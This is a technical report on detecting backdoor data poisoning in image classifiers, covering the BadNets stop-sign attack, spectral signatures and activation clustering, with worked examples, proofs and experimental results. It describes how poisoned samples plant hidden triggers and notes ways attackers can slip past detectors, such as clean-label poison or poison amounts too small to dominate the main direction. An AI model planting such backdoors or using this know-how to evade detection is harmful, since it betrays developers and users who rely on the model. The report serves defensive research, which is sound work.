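# Detecting backdoor poisoning by anomaly detection, before and during training

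## Backdoor poisoning and the points at which it can be detected

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output the attacker chose. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants the rule without access to the model, by adding a few altered samples to its training data. The model then learns the rule during ordinary training. Developers who collect data from the web, crowdworkers or their own users can seldom check every item, so they may train such a rule into a model without noticing. But the altered samples differ from the rest of the data in some way, and one family of defenses tries to find them by anomaly detection.

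### The stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack. They used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, divided into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, changed its label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. On signs without the square, its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

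An accuracy test on ordinary signs would have revealed almost nothing, and the same is true for much simpler models. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares a backdoor with label errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels lowered a logistic regression's accuracy by 7 percentage points. Stamping a small white square on 20% of the images and relabeling those as "0" lowered the same kind of model's accuracy by only a quarter of a point, but the model read 98.8% of the test digits with the square as zeros.

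### What the attacker and the defender control

Gu and his co-authors considered a strong attacker, an outside contractor who trains the network for a customer and can change anything in the process. The defenses described here address a weaker attacker, who can add or alter part of the training data while the defender does the training. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this "partial control". A dishonest crowdworker or a compromised data source would fit this description.

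Papers differ in how much they assume this attacker knows. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes the attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) assumes no such access or knowledge, yet about 50 poisoned samples in a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

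The defender has the whole dataset, can inspect any layer of the network and can change the training procedure. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class (the label that the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive), which samples are poisoned, or whether there is an attack at all.

A person looking through the sign photographs could spot a stop sign labeled "speed limit". Clean-label attacks avoid this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so that every label looks correct. In the running example, the attacker adds the stickers to speed-limit signs. The model can already predict the label from the sign itself, so learning the sticker helps it less, and such attacks typically need more poisoned samples. The US standards institute NIST (2025) nevertheless considers them the more realistic threat, because attackers often can't control the labels.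 For example, someone can submit a malicious program to a shared malware database, but antivirus software will label it.

### Why a poisoned image stands out inside the network

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the output of the layer before it by learned weights, adds learned offsets and applies a simple nonlinear function:

a_i = φ(W_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

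The vector a_i is the image's representation in layer i. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of color, and later layers to shapes and whole objects.

A trigger is a tiny change in the raw pixels. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers, and a one-pixel trigger changes three of them. Two ordinary photographs of birds differ far more than that in pose, light and background. Tran and colleagues ran their outlier test directly on the pixels and found the signal too weak, even after they switched off the random flips and shifts that would have moved the trigger around. The same test separated poisoned from clean images well in a late layer of a trained network. Their explanation is that training strengthens whatever predicts the label, and the trigger alone predicts the target class very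 well, so the network amplifies it through successive layers.

Gu and colleagues saw this in the traffic-sign networks, where three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons responded as usual. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), which later tested a detector on the same kind of sticker attack, describes a second trace. The network labels a genuine speed-limit sign correctly because of its speed-limit features, but it gives a stickered stop sign the same label because of its stop-sign features together with the sticker. The representation of the stickered sign therefore contains traces of both the trigger and the original class. A clean-label attack leaves only the trigger's trace, because the image really does belong to the target class.

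The representation vectors of clean and poisoned images separate along particular directions, which a detector has to find. Other statistics may not show the difference. When Tran and his co-authors compared the lengths of the vectors, clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily.

### Measuring attacks and detectors

Evaluators measure a backdoor attack by its success rate and the model's clean accuracy. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Evaluators normally leave out inputs that truly belong to that class, because a model without a backdoor should also assign them to it. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs.

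A detector gives every training sample an outlier score and flags the samples above some threshold. Three ratios describe the outcome:

- Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake.
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned.

Poisoned examples are rare, so a detector with a low false positive rate can still have poor precision. For example, if 600 of 60,000 images (1%) are poisoned, a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate flags 570 poisoned images and 2,970 clean ones, which is a precision of 16%.

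Two further measures summarize a detector's performance over all thresholds. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50%. AUPR is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where guessing gives roughly the poisoning rate. The two can differ widely. *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy* (Du, Jia and Song, 2019) trained an ordinary network on MNIST with 1% poison and ranked the samples by their loss, which measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label. The AUROC was 95.2%, but the AUPR was 27.0%.

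A defender who only wants to clean a dataset can often tolerate false alarms, since losing 3,000 clean images out of 60,000 does little harm. Missed poison is a bigger concern. If an attacker plants 500 samples and the detector finds 90% of them, 50 remain, which was enough for the face-recognition attack to succeed. The number needed varies between datasets, so a convincing evaluation includes retraining the model on the cleaned data and measuring the attack success rate again.

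The poisoning rate needs care as well, because authors count it in two ways. Guo and colleagues write α for the share of poisoned samples in the whole dataset and β for their share in a single class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. The 250 altered images with which Tran, Li and Mądry planted a backdoor are therefore 5% of one class but only 0.5% of the dataset. (If the altered images come on top of the originals and the denominator includes them, β drops to 4.8%.)

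The gap between the two figures grows with the number of classes. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found that the most common poisoning rates are 1% and 5% of the dataset. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so an attacker who relabels 1% of the dataset puts about 500 poisoned images into the target class, as many as it has clean ones. At 5%, poisoned images outnumber clean ones in that class by about five to one, which violates the assumption of a detector that examines each class separately and expects poison to be the minority.

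### Four stages and a misleading name

Defenders can act at four stages, which *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) calls pre-training, in-training, post-training and inference. In the traffic sign example, they can search the photographs for altered ones before the final training, change the training procedure, examine the finished network for a backdoor, or check each camera image on the road for a trigger. A customer who buys a ready-made model can examine only the finished network and its inputs. This report covers searching the training data for anomalies, which happens before and during the final training.

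Most of the well-known "pre-training" detectors train a network on the poisoned data, because they need representations in which the poison stands out. The algorithms of Tran, Li and Mądry and of Chen, Carvalho and their co-authors, for example, both begin by training on the untrusted dataset. There are exceptions, such as VDC, which asks a language model whether an image's content matches its label and needs no such network. The term "pre-training", which also refers to the first stage of training a language model, can therefore mislead, and two published descriptions are wrong for most of the well-known detectors. NIST describes data sanitization as removing poisoned samples "before the ML training is performed", and Abad and colleagues write that a pre-training defender "has not yet started the actual training process".

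As a result, surveys classify the same methods differently. Abad and colleagues list spectral signatures (Tran et al.) as an in-training defense. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists it as post-training, along with activation clustering, but lists SPECTRE, a later refinement of spectral signatures, as pre-training. *MM-BD* (2022) treats all removal of suspicious training samples as a defense during training. Counts of defenses per stage are therefore of little use. The survey by Abad and colleagues puts pre-training and hybrid defenses at less than 5% of the literature, but it classifies spectral signatures elsewhere, so that figure must understate how common data inspection is.

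### The two pipelines

What a defender actually does is a better guide than the labels. In data inspection, the defender finds and removes poisoned samples before training the final model:

1. Train a network on the full dataset, poison included. This network learns the backdoor.
2. Run every training sample through it and record the representation in a late layer.
3. Within each class, compute an outlier score for every sample, or split the samples into clusters.
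4. Remove the samples with the highest scores, or the suspicious cluster.
5. Throw the network away and train a new one on what is left.

An in-training defense changes the training procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor, or so that the poisoned samples reveal themselves as it learns. In the version of Du and colleagues it runs as follows:

1. Limit how strongly any single sample can change the network in one training step, and add random noise to each step.
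2. Train on the full dataset under these restrictions. The network picks up patterns that many samples share and largely misses the rare ones.
3. Compute the loss of every training sample. A stickered stop sign with the label "speed limit" now has a high loss, because the network still reads it as a stop sign.
4. Flag the samples with the highest loss. The network itself may already be usable, since it has not learned the backdoor.

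Data inspection works only if the throwaway network has learned the backdoor, since otherwise there is no amplified trigger to find. Flagging samples by high loss, however, works only while the network has not learned it. When Du, Jia and Song trained an ordinary network, without limits or noise, on data with 0.5% poison, the attack succeeded 48% of the time and ranking samples by loss gave an AUPR of 73%. With 1% poison, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and the AUPR fell to the 27% mentioned above, because the network had learned the backdoor and the poisoned samples no longer looked like errors.

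Anti-backdoor learning, an in-training defense, flags samples whose loss is unusually low early in training. It relies on the observation that networks fit poisoned samples faster than clean ones.

### An unusual kind of anomaly

Du and his co-authors call poisoned samples outliers that attackers add on purpose, and they give a precise definition. Let h* be the model with the lowest expected loss on clean data, and l(h*, z) its loss on a sample z. A sample z̃ is an outlier if

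l(h*, z̃) − E[l(h*, z)] ≥ T

where E is the average over clean data and T a constant that depends only on the clean data. The stickered stop sign with the label "speed limit" meets this definition, since an ideal sign reader would call it a stop sign and so incur a large loss. A speed-limit sign with a sticker and its correct label does not, provided that the sign is still easy to read. The definition fits attacks that change labels much better than clean-label ones.

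Ordinary outliers also tend to differ from one another. One photograph is blurred, another is mislabeled, and a third shows a sign half covered in snow. Poisoned samples are few, but they usually share a trigger and a label, and this repetition makes the model learn the rule. Several hundred samples that deviate in the same direction shift the mean of their class and increase its variance along that direction, which a statistical test can detect. But a detector that looks for isolated points will miss them, because each poisoned sample has many close neighbors. Harmless data can also contain small groups of similar samples. If one town puts an inventory sticker on its speed-limit signs, photographs from that town may look much like an attack.

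The remaining difference is that an attacker chose these anomalies. The attacker can use fewer samples, which makes them harder to find but also weakens the backdoor, or can design the trigger to evade a known detector. Only about 58% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed had been tested against an attacker who adapts to them. For the others, the published detection rates apply only to attackers who did not try to evade the defense.

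## Spectral signatures (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018)

Tran and colleagues' detector relies on the extra variance that poisoned samples add to the representations of their class. It finds the direction in which those representations vary most and removes the samples that lie farthest out along it. The method is named after the spectrum of the covariance matrix, which is the list of variances along the main directions of the data. A group of poisoned samples typically adds one large value to that list.

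### The algorithm

The defender needs the labeled dataset, a network to train and an upper bound m on the number of poisoned samples. The method then runs as follows:

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Take the n samples x_1, ..., x_n that carry one label, run them through the network and record their representations R(x_i), each a vector of d numbers.
3. Compute the mean R̄ of these vectors and subtract it from each of them. The results form the rows of an n × d matrix M.
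4. Find the top right singular vector v of M. This is the vector of length 1 for which the sum of the squared projections, Σ ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)², is largest. Statisticians know it as the first principal component.
5. Give each sample the outlier score τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².
6. Remove the 1.5m samples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, pool what remains and train a new network on it from a random start.

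Without the centering in step 3, v would mostly point from the origin toward the class mean, a direction that is little help in telling the samples apart. Step 5 uses a square because v and −v fit equally well, so the poison may lie on either side. The factor 1.5 leaves a margin for clean samples that score higher than some of the poison.

Tran and colleagues report that the method worked with many of the later layers of their network. They chose the second-to-last residual unit because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. They could compare layers this way because, unlike a real defender, they had planted the poison themselves and knew which images were poisoned.

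### A worked example

Suppose ten images are labeled "speed limit". Eight show genuine speed-limit signs, and two show stop signs with a sticker. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the network represents each image by two numbers, which are the same for both stickered signs.

| Image | Representation | Length | Projection on v | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine 1 | (8, 2) | 8.2 | −1.6 | 2.56 |
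| Genuine 2 | (6, 2) | 6.3 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| Genuine 3 | (7, 3) | 7.6 | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| Genuine 4 | (7, 1) | 7.1 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| Genuine 5 | (8, 3) | 8.5 | −0.8 | 0.64 |
| Genuine 6 | (8, 1) | 8.1 | −2.4 | 5.76 |
| Genuine 7 | (6, 3) | 6.7 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Genuine 8 | (6, 1) | 6.1 | −1.2 | 1.44 |
| Stickered 1 | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 4.0 | 16.00 |
| Stickered 2 | (4, 6) | 7.2 | 4.0 | 16.00 |

The mean of all ten vectors is (6.4, 2.8). The genuine signs center on (7, 2) and the stickered ones are at (4, 6), so the direction from the first group to the second is (−3, 4). The genuine signs vary equally in all directions, so the poison alone determines the direction in which the class varies most, v = (−0.6, 0.8). The squared projections sum to 46 along v and only 6 at right angles to it.

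For the first genuine sign, subtracting the mean gives (1.6, −0.8). Its projection on v is 1.6 × (−0.6) + (−0.8) × 0.8 = −1.6, so its score is 2.56. Both stickered signs score 16. A defender who assumes two poisoned samples removes three images: the two stickered signs and genuine sign 6. Ranking by vector length would remove three genuine signs instead, because the stickered signs rank exactly in the middle by length.

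### A condition that guarantees separation

Real classes are not so tidy, and Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the score must work. Let D be the distribution of clean representations in a class, W that of poisoned ones, and ε the share of poison in the class, below one half. The defender sees the mixture F = (1 − ε)D + εW, with mean μ_F. They call D and W ε-spectrally separable if there is a threshold t such that

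- fewer than a share ε of clean samples have |(X − μ_F) · v| > t, and
- fewer than a share ε of poisoned samples have |(X − μ_F) · v| < t,

where v is the direction in which F varies most. Lemma 3.1 states that if neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and their means μ_D and μ_W satisfy

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then the two groups are ε-spectrally separable. The example above meets the condition. The genuine signs have a variance of 0.75, the poison makes up 20% of the class, and 6 × 0.75/0.2 = 22.5, while the squared distance between the means is 25.

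The proof has two parts. The first shows that v points roughly from one mean to the other. Write Δ = μ_D − μ_W. The covariance matrix of the mixture is

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is the variance that the gap between the groups creates. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². But it is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v · Δ)². Putting the two bounds together gives

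(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

Under the assumption of the lemma, the subtracted term is at most a third of ‖Δ‖², so (v · Δ)² ≥ (2/3)‖Δ‖² ≥ 4σ²/ε. After projection on v, the two means are therefore still at least 2σ/√ε apart. (The paper's own intermediate lemma states only 2σ²/ε, but its proof yields 4σ²/ε, and the next step needs the larger figure.)

The second part uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with finite variance, at most a fraction ε of the samples lies more than σ/√ε from their mean. If the projected means are 2σ/√ε apart, a threshold halfway between them leaves at most a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side.

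The published proof doesn't account for how the poison shifts the mean of the mixture toward itself. The scores measure distance from that mean, so the shift multiplies the usable gap by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 5%, the proof's constant of 6 is still just large enough, but at 10% this argument would need about 7.4. Tran and colleagues call their constants "somewhat arbitrary", and the difference has no important consequences.

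A more practical weakness is that the definition of separability allows a fraction just under ε of the clean samples to rank above all the poisoned ones. With 5,000 clean and 250 poisoned images, nearly 240 clean images could top the list. Removing the top 1.5 × 250 = 375 images would then remove only about 137 of the poisoned ones. So even where the lemma applies, it guarantees the removal of only a little more than half the poison.

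### Why the lemma does not explain the results

The required distance between the means is √(6/ε) standard deviations, so it grows as poison becomes rarer. It is about 11σ at ε = 5% and about 35σ at ε = 0.5%, or 25 images among 5,000. A finite-sample version of the lemma, in the paper's appendix, replaces the 6 with 10 and so requires an even larger distance.

Tran and colleagues do not check whether their networks met this condition, but their published statistics allow a rough calculation. In one experiment they added airplanes with a trigger to the class "bird", which moved the mean representation of the class by 6.194. A plot from the same part of the paper uses 500 poisoned images and 5,000 clean ones, so 1/11 of the images are poisoned. If the statistics come from the same mix, the distance between the clean and poisoned means was 6.194 × 11, or about 68.

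For the clean birds, the largest singular value was 1,194. The paper labels it a singular value of the covariance matrix, but the figures are consistent only if they are singular values of the centered matrix M. Dividing by the square root of 5,000 gives a standard deviation σ of about 16.9 in the most variable direction. With ε = 1/11, the lemma requires a distance of √66 × 16.9, or about 137. The actual distance was half that. For cars that carried a trigger and the label "cat", the same calculation gives a distance of about 81, where the lemma requires 117.

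The number of poisoned images was almost certainly 500 rather than 250. With 250, the distance would be about 130, which would raise the first singular value of the poisoned class above 2,000, but Tran and colleagues report 1,613.

The method still worked in these experiments. The lemma's condition is sufficient but very cautious, because Chebyshev's inequality must hold even for the worst possible distribution. A distance of 68 is about four standard deviations. If the projections of both groups were bell-shaped with that spread, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify only about 2% of each group, whereas Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that the share is at most 25%. The method's success therefore depends on how real networks arrange their representations, which only experiments can show.

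### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet, a standard image classifier, with eight pairs of source and target classes. They picked four by hand (airplane to bird, automobile to cat, cat to dog, horse to deer) and four at random (automobile to dog, ship to frog, truck to bird, cat to horse). The trigger was either a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random position and color. For each backdoor they added 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target class, and measured the attack success rate on 1,000 test images of the source class with the trigger added.

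The table below includes the worst runs. Its last column gives the share of triggered images that a network trained on clean data assigned to the target class.

| Target class | Poison added | Attack success before | Poison left after removal | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
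| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Deer | 250 | 97.0% | 1 | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In 20 of the 36 runs with this network, the method removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the attack success rate was never more than 1.5 percentage points above that of a clean network. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.2% and 93.0%, compared with 92.7% for a network trained on clean data. The results on VGG, an older type of network, were similar. In runs with 500 poisoned images, at most 23 remained.

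In all four runs that left ten or more poisoned images, the attack had initially succeeded less than 90% of the time. This fits the explanation that training amplifies the trigger, since a network that has only partly learned the backdoor amplifies it less. The leftover images did no harm in these experiments because they were too few to plant the backdoor again. But an attacker could use an amount of poison that is too small to dominate v and still large enough to work. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) later found such a range, between about 64 and 256 poisoned images, in which the spectral signature method removed mostly clean data.

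The score needs both a trained representation and the right direction. It failed on raw pixels, and projecting the representations onto a random direction instead of v did not separate the 500 poisoned images from the 5,000 clean ones.

Tran and colleagues also tested the method on a more varied class, "pets", which they made by merging cats and dogs. When automobiles with a trigger were labelled "pets", the method removed all the poison in all eight runs. When pets with a trigger were labelled "automobile", at most six poisoned images remained. After retraining, the attack success rate was 0.3% or lower in every run.

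### The cost in clean images

The defender has to guess how many poisoned samples there are. If the guess is too low, the backdoor stays in place. For example, a defender who expects 100 poisoned images when there are 500 removes 150 images from the target class, so at least 350 poisoned images remain, which is more than the number that planted a backdoor in most of the experiments above. If the guess is too high, the defender discards clean data.

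The defender also does not know the target class, so the algorithm removes images from every class. With a guess of 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total. At most 250 of these can be poisoned, so precision is at most 6.7%. Doubling the guess removes 7,500 images, about 15% of the dataset, but doesn't change the maximum precision, which depends only on the number of classes. With 100 classes, the maximum would be 0.67%. If the dataset has not been poisoned, all the removed images are clean.

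Ranking all the images in a single list would not solve this, because each class has its own v and spread. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), which applies the score to medical images, therefore converts each score into a percentile within its class. This makes the classes comparable, but every class then has a top 10%, whether or not it is poisoned. Finding the target class first and trimming only that one, as Hayase and colleagues do, would help.

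On CIFAR-10, losing clean images does little harm to accuracy. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui et al., 2024) re-tested the method, removing a fixed 15% of the data. Clean accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points in six of seven attacks, and rose in the seventh because the undefended network had done unusually badly. Protection varied much more between attacks than in the original experiments. Attack success fell from about 100% to below 2% for three attacks that spread their trigger over the whole image, and from 67% to 1.3% for a single-pixel trigger. For a small patch in the corner, one of the simplest triggers, it fell only from 93% to 89%.

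On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, the same defense reduced the average attack success rate only from 74% to 51%. A likely reason is that poison made up a large share of each target class. The six attacks together covered about 10% of the dataset, or 1.7% each on average, while an average class holds only 2.3% of the images, so poison makes up about 40% of a typical target class. As that share approaches one half, the class mean moves to the midpoint between the clean and poisoned samples. Both groups are then equally far from the mean, so the score cannot be used to distinguish them, even if the network separates them well.

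### Harmless groups that look like poison

The method removes the examples that lie farthest out along the main direction of variation, without checking whether an attacker put them there. This was the main objection from reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Two of the four reviewers pointed out that a class can contain natural subgroups, such as bears, dogs and cats in a class "mammals". One of them remained unconvinced after the rebuttal and still rated the paper just below the bar for acceptance, complaining that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers, or classes made up of clearly distinct groups, would fool the algorithm. The same two reviewers asked how an attacker could get around the defense, and one of them criticized the reliance on a single dataset. Another reviewer asked how much computation the matrix decomposition requires. This concern seems minor,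 since the method needs only the first singular vector of one matrix per class, and training the second network takes far longer.

Harmless groups are a more serious concern. By the covariance formula, a group that makes up a share p of a class and lies at a distance δ from the rest adds p(1 − p)δ² to the variance in its direction. At equal distance, a harmless group with a 10% share adds 0.09δ² and a poisoned group with a 5% share adds 0.0475δ². If the two lie in different directions, v aligns with the harmless group's direction. The algorithm then removes harmless samples and may keep the poisoned ones.

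The "pets" experiment only partly addresses this. Cats and dogs each make up half of the merged class, so by the formula even a moderate distance between them would have dominated v. It did not, which suggests that the network placed them close together. This is plausible, because separating cats from dogs doesn't help a network predict a label they share. But some harmless groups do help to predict the label. The town's inventory sticker from the earlier example appears only on speed-limit signs, so it predicts the label as well as a trigger would, and a network would tend to amplify it for the same reason.

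*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023), which Mądry co-authored, takes this further. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto photographs of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained network's prediction toward "cat". The altered photographs look plausible, and a dataset in which cats happened to wear hats more often would have the same effect. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no detector can distinguish a trigger from a rare natural feature without some assumption about the data or the attack. Spectral signatures relies on the assumption that poisoned and clean samples separate in the representations, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that violates it.

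Removing unusual samples can do harm that average accuracy doesn't show, because the samples most at risk belong to small groups that barely affect the average. *Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy on the worst-served group separately. It tested EPIc, which drops samples whose gradients are isolated from the others during training, rather than spectral signatures. In one comparison, accuracy on the worst-served group was 55% when the defense spared the minority samples and 41% when it removed them along with the poison. The 2018 experiments report only overall clean accuracy, which would not have revealed such a loss.

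### A use in federated learning

The algorithm requires a single defender with access to all the data. In federated learning nobody has that access, because many participants train a shared model on their own devices and a central server only averages the parameters they send back. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian et al., 2026) therefore has each participant compute the spectral score locally, class by class, in every round of training. Each participant flags samples whose projection on v is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the class average. They also flag samples using a second method, which splits every class into two clusters and selects the smaller one.

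Each participant trains a small generator on the flagged samples instead of deleting them. The generator is a network that produces artificial images resembling those samples, and the participant sends it to the server along with the usual update. The server averages the generators. After training, it uses the averaged generator to produce 1,000 artificial images and retrains the shared model to spread its predictions evenly over all classes on these images. At the same time, it trains the model on 500 clean images with their correct labels to preserve its normal accuracy.

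Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 participants, of whom 20% to 40% were malicious and poisoned 30% of their own data. Averaged over three types of attack, the method cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 98.4% to 4.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 77.9%. On GTSRB, the attack success rate fell from 99.1% to 3.9% and clean accuracy from 96.2% to 91.2%.

They also ran the CIFAR-10 experiments with each detector switched off in turn. Averaged over their nine settings, clustering alone gave an attack success rate of 5.8% and a clean accuracy of 70.7%. The spectral score alone gave 5.3% and 77.0%, close to the full method. The score therefore helped mainly by preserving clean accuracy, presumably because the generators learned from fewer harmless images.

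The threshold applies to the projection itself, not its square. Since the sign of v is arbitrary, a one-sided threshold can end up on the side away from the poison unless the software fixes the sign. Each participant also holds only about 500 CIFAR-10 images, spread unevenly over ten classes, which is very little data for estimating a main direction of variation.

Wehbi and colleagues' larger assumption is that attackers can tamper only with their data and will follow the rest of the procedure faithfully to avoid exclusion. Each attacker must run the detector on its own poisoned data, train the generator on what the detector flags and send the result to the server. An attacker who trained the generator on clean images instead would withhold the information that the server needs to remove the backdoor.

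## Activation clustering (Chen and others, 2018)

The spectral score ranks the samples in a class by how far out they lie, and the defender removes the highest-ranked samples even if the class contains no poison. Activation clustering tests whether a class consists of two groups. If one group turns out to be poison, the defender removes all of it, and if the class looks like a single group, the defender removes nothing.

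### Why poison should form its own group

Chen and colleagues observe that a backdoored network gives genuine speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label for different reasons. They argue that this difference should exceed the ordinary variation among speed-limit signs. The network still has to tell normal stop signs from normal speed-limit signs, so it keeps their activations apart in its last hidden layer. A stickered stop sign still looks mostly like a stop sign, so its activations should be close to those of other stop signs. Training does not push the network to separate one speed-limit sign from another, so their activations should stay close together.

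In a plot of their handwritten-digit data, the poisoned digits lie close to genuine digits of the class they came from, which fits this account. The argument applies only to attacks that change labels, since clean-label poison doesn't come from another class.

### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the whole dataset, poison included.
2. Run every training sample through it, record the activations of the last hidden layer and group them by class.
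3. Within each class, reduce every activation vector to 10 numbers by independent component analysis, which looks for directions along which the data vary independently of one another.
4. Split the class into two clusters with 2-means.
5. Test whether either cluster is poison.

Step 3 is there because distances become less informative in very high dimensions, where near and far points look increasingly alike. Chen and colleagues found that independent components worked better than principal components, and that 6, 10 or 14 of them gave about the same results. In step 4, 2-means places two centers μ_1 and μ_2 so as to minimize

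Σ min(‖z_i − μ_1‖², ‖z_i − μ_2‖²),

where z_i is the reduced vector of sample i. Each sample then joins the cluster of its nearer center.

In the earlier worked example, 2-means puts the eight genuine signs in one cluster and the two stickered signs in the other. Without the stickered signs, it splits the eight genuine signs into two groups of four. Because 2-means always returns two clusters, a split alone does not show that the data is poisoned.

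### Three tests for a suspicious cluster

In exclusionary reclassification, the most thorough test, the defender trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's samples. Let l be the number of samples the new network assigns to the label they carry, and p the number it assigns to the most common other class. If l/p is below 1, the defender treats the cluster as poison. A network trained without the stickered images should classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign, so the most common other class also shows which class the poisoned samples came from.

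Comparing the sizes of the clusters takes much less computation. In these experiments, clean classes often split roughly in half, while a class with 15% poison split into clusters of 15% and 85%. A defender who assumes that poison makes up at most 20% of any class can therefore flag every cluster below that size.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each sample, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), and the class's score is the average over its samples. A score near 1 means the two clusters are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means the clustering has split a single group. In the ten-sign example, the score is 0.71 with the stickered signs and 0.26 without them. Real activations, with ten dimensions and thousands of samples, scored much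 lower, and Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 for defenders who have no trusted data to calibrate it.

Their results for the digit 4 in MNIST illustrate all three tests. In the poisoned version, 15% of the images labeled "4" were 3s with a trigger.

| | Poisoned class | Clean class |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster sizes | 15% and 85% | 30% and 70% |
| Left-out samples classified as "4" | 0% | 86% |
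| Left-out samples classified as "3" (the source) | 92% | not applicable |
| l/p | 0 | 15.47 |
| Silhouette score | 0.22 | 0.09 |

The new network classified nearly all the left-out poisoned samples as 3s, which gives l/p = 0. For the clean class, a score of 15.47 means that only 5.6% of the samples were assigned to the most common wrong class. A size limit of 20% and a silhouette threshold of 0.15 also lead to the correct result here.

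Across the ten classes that they tested in both versions, only retraining separated poisoned from clean by a wide margin. Its score was at most 0.13 for the poisoned classes and at least 3.54 for the clean ones. Some of the published scores don't match the percentages printed beside them, but the gap is wide enough that this doesn't change the verdicts. Size also separated them, but only narrowly. The smaller cluster held 30% of the clean 4s, and 29% of a class of warning signs in which 30% of the images were poison. The silhouette scores overlapped. Two poisoned classes scored 0.10 and 0.09, while three clean ones scored 0.11.

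Chen and colleagues therefore recommend retraining, but it takes a lot of computation. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) point out in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* that testing both clusters of K classes requires training 2K new networks, or 86 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. The test also requires clusters that separate the poison well from the clean images. If much of the poison is in the cluster kept for training, the new network learns the backdoor and again assigns the left-out poison to the target class. Clean-label poison should pass the test even after a perfect split, because a network that hasn't learned the trigger still gives those images the label they carry.

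### Digits, traffic signs and movie reviews

In the MNIST experiments, Chen and colleagues inverted a few pixels in the corner of each poisoned image and labeled it as the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. Poison made up 10% of every class. Clustering the activations classified 99.97% of the samples correctly as poisoned or clean, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.96%. Results at 15% and 33% poison were nearly identical. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave an F1 score of 15.8% at 10% poison and 86.4% at 33%.

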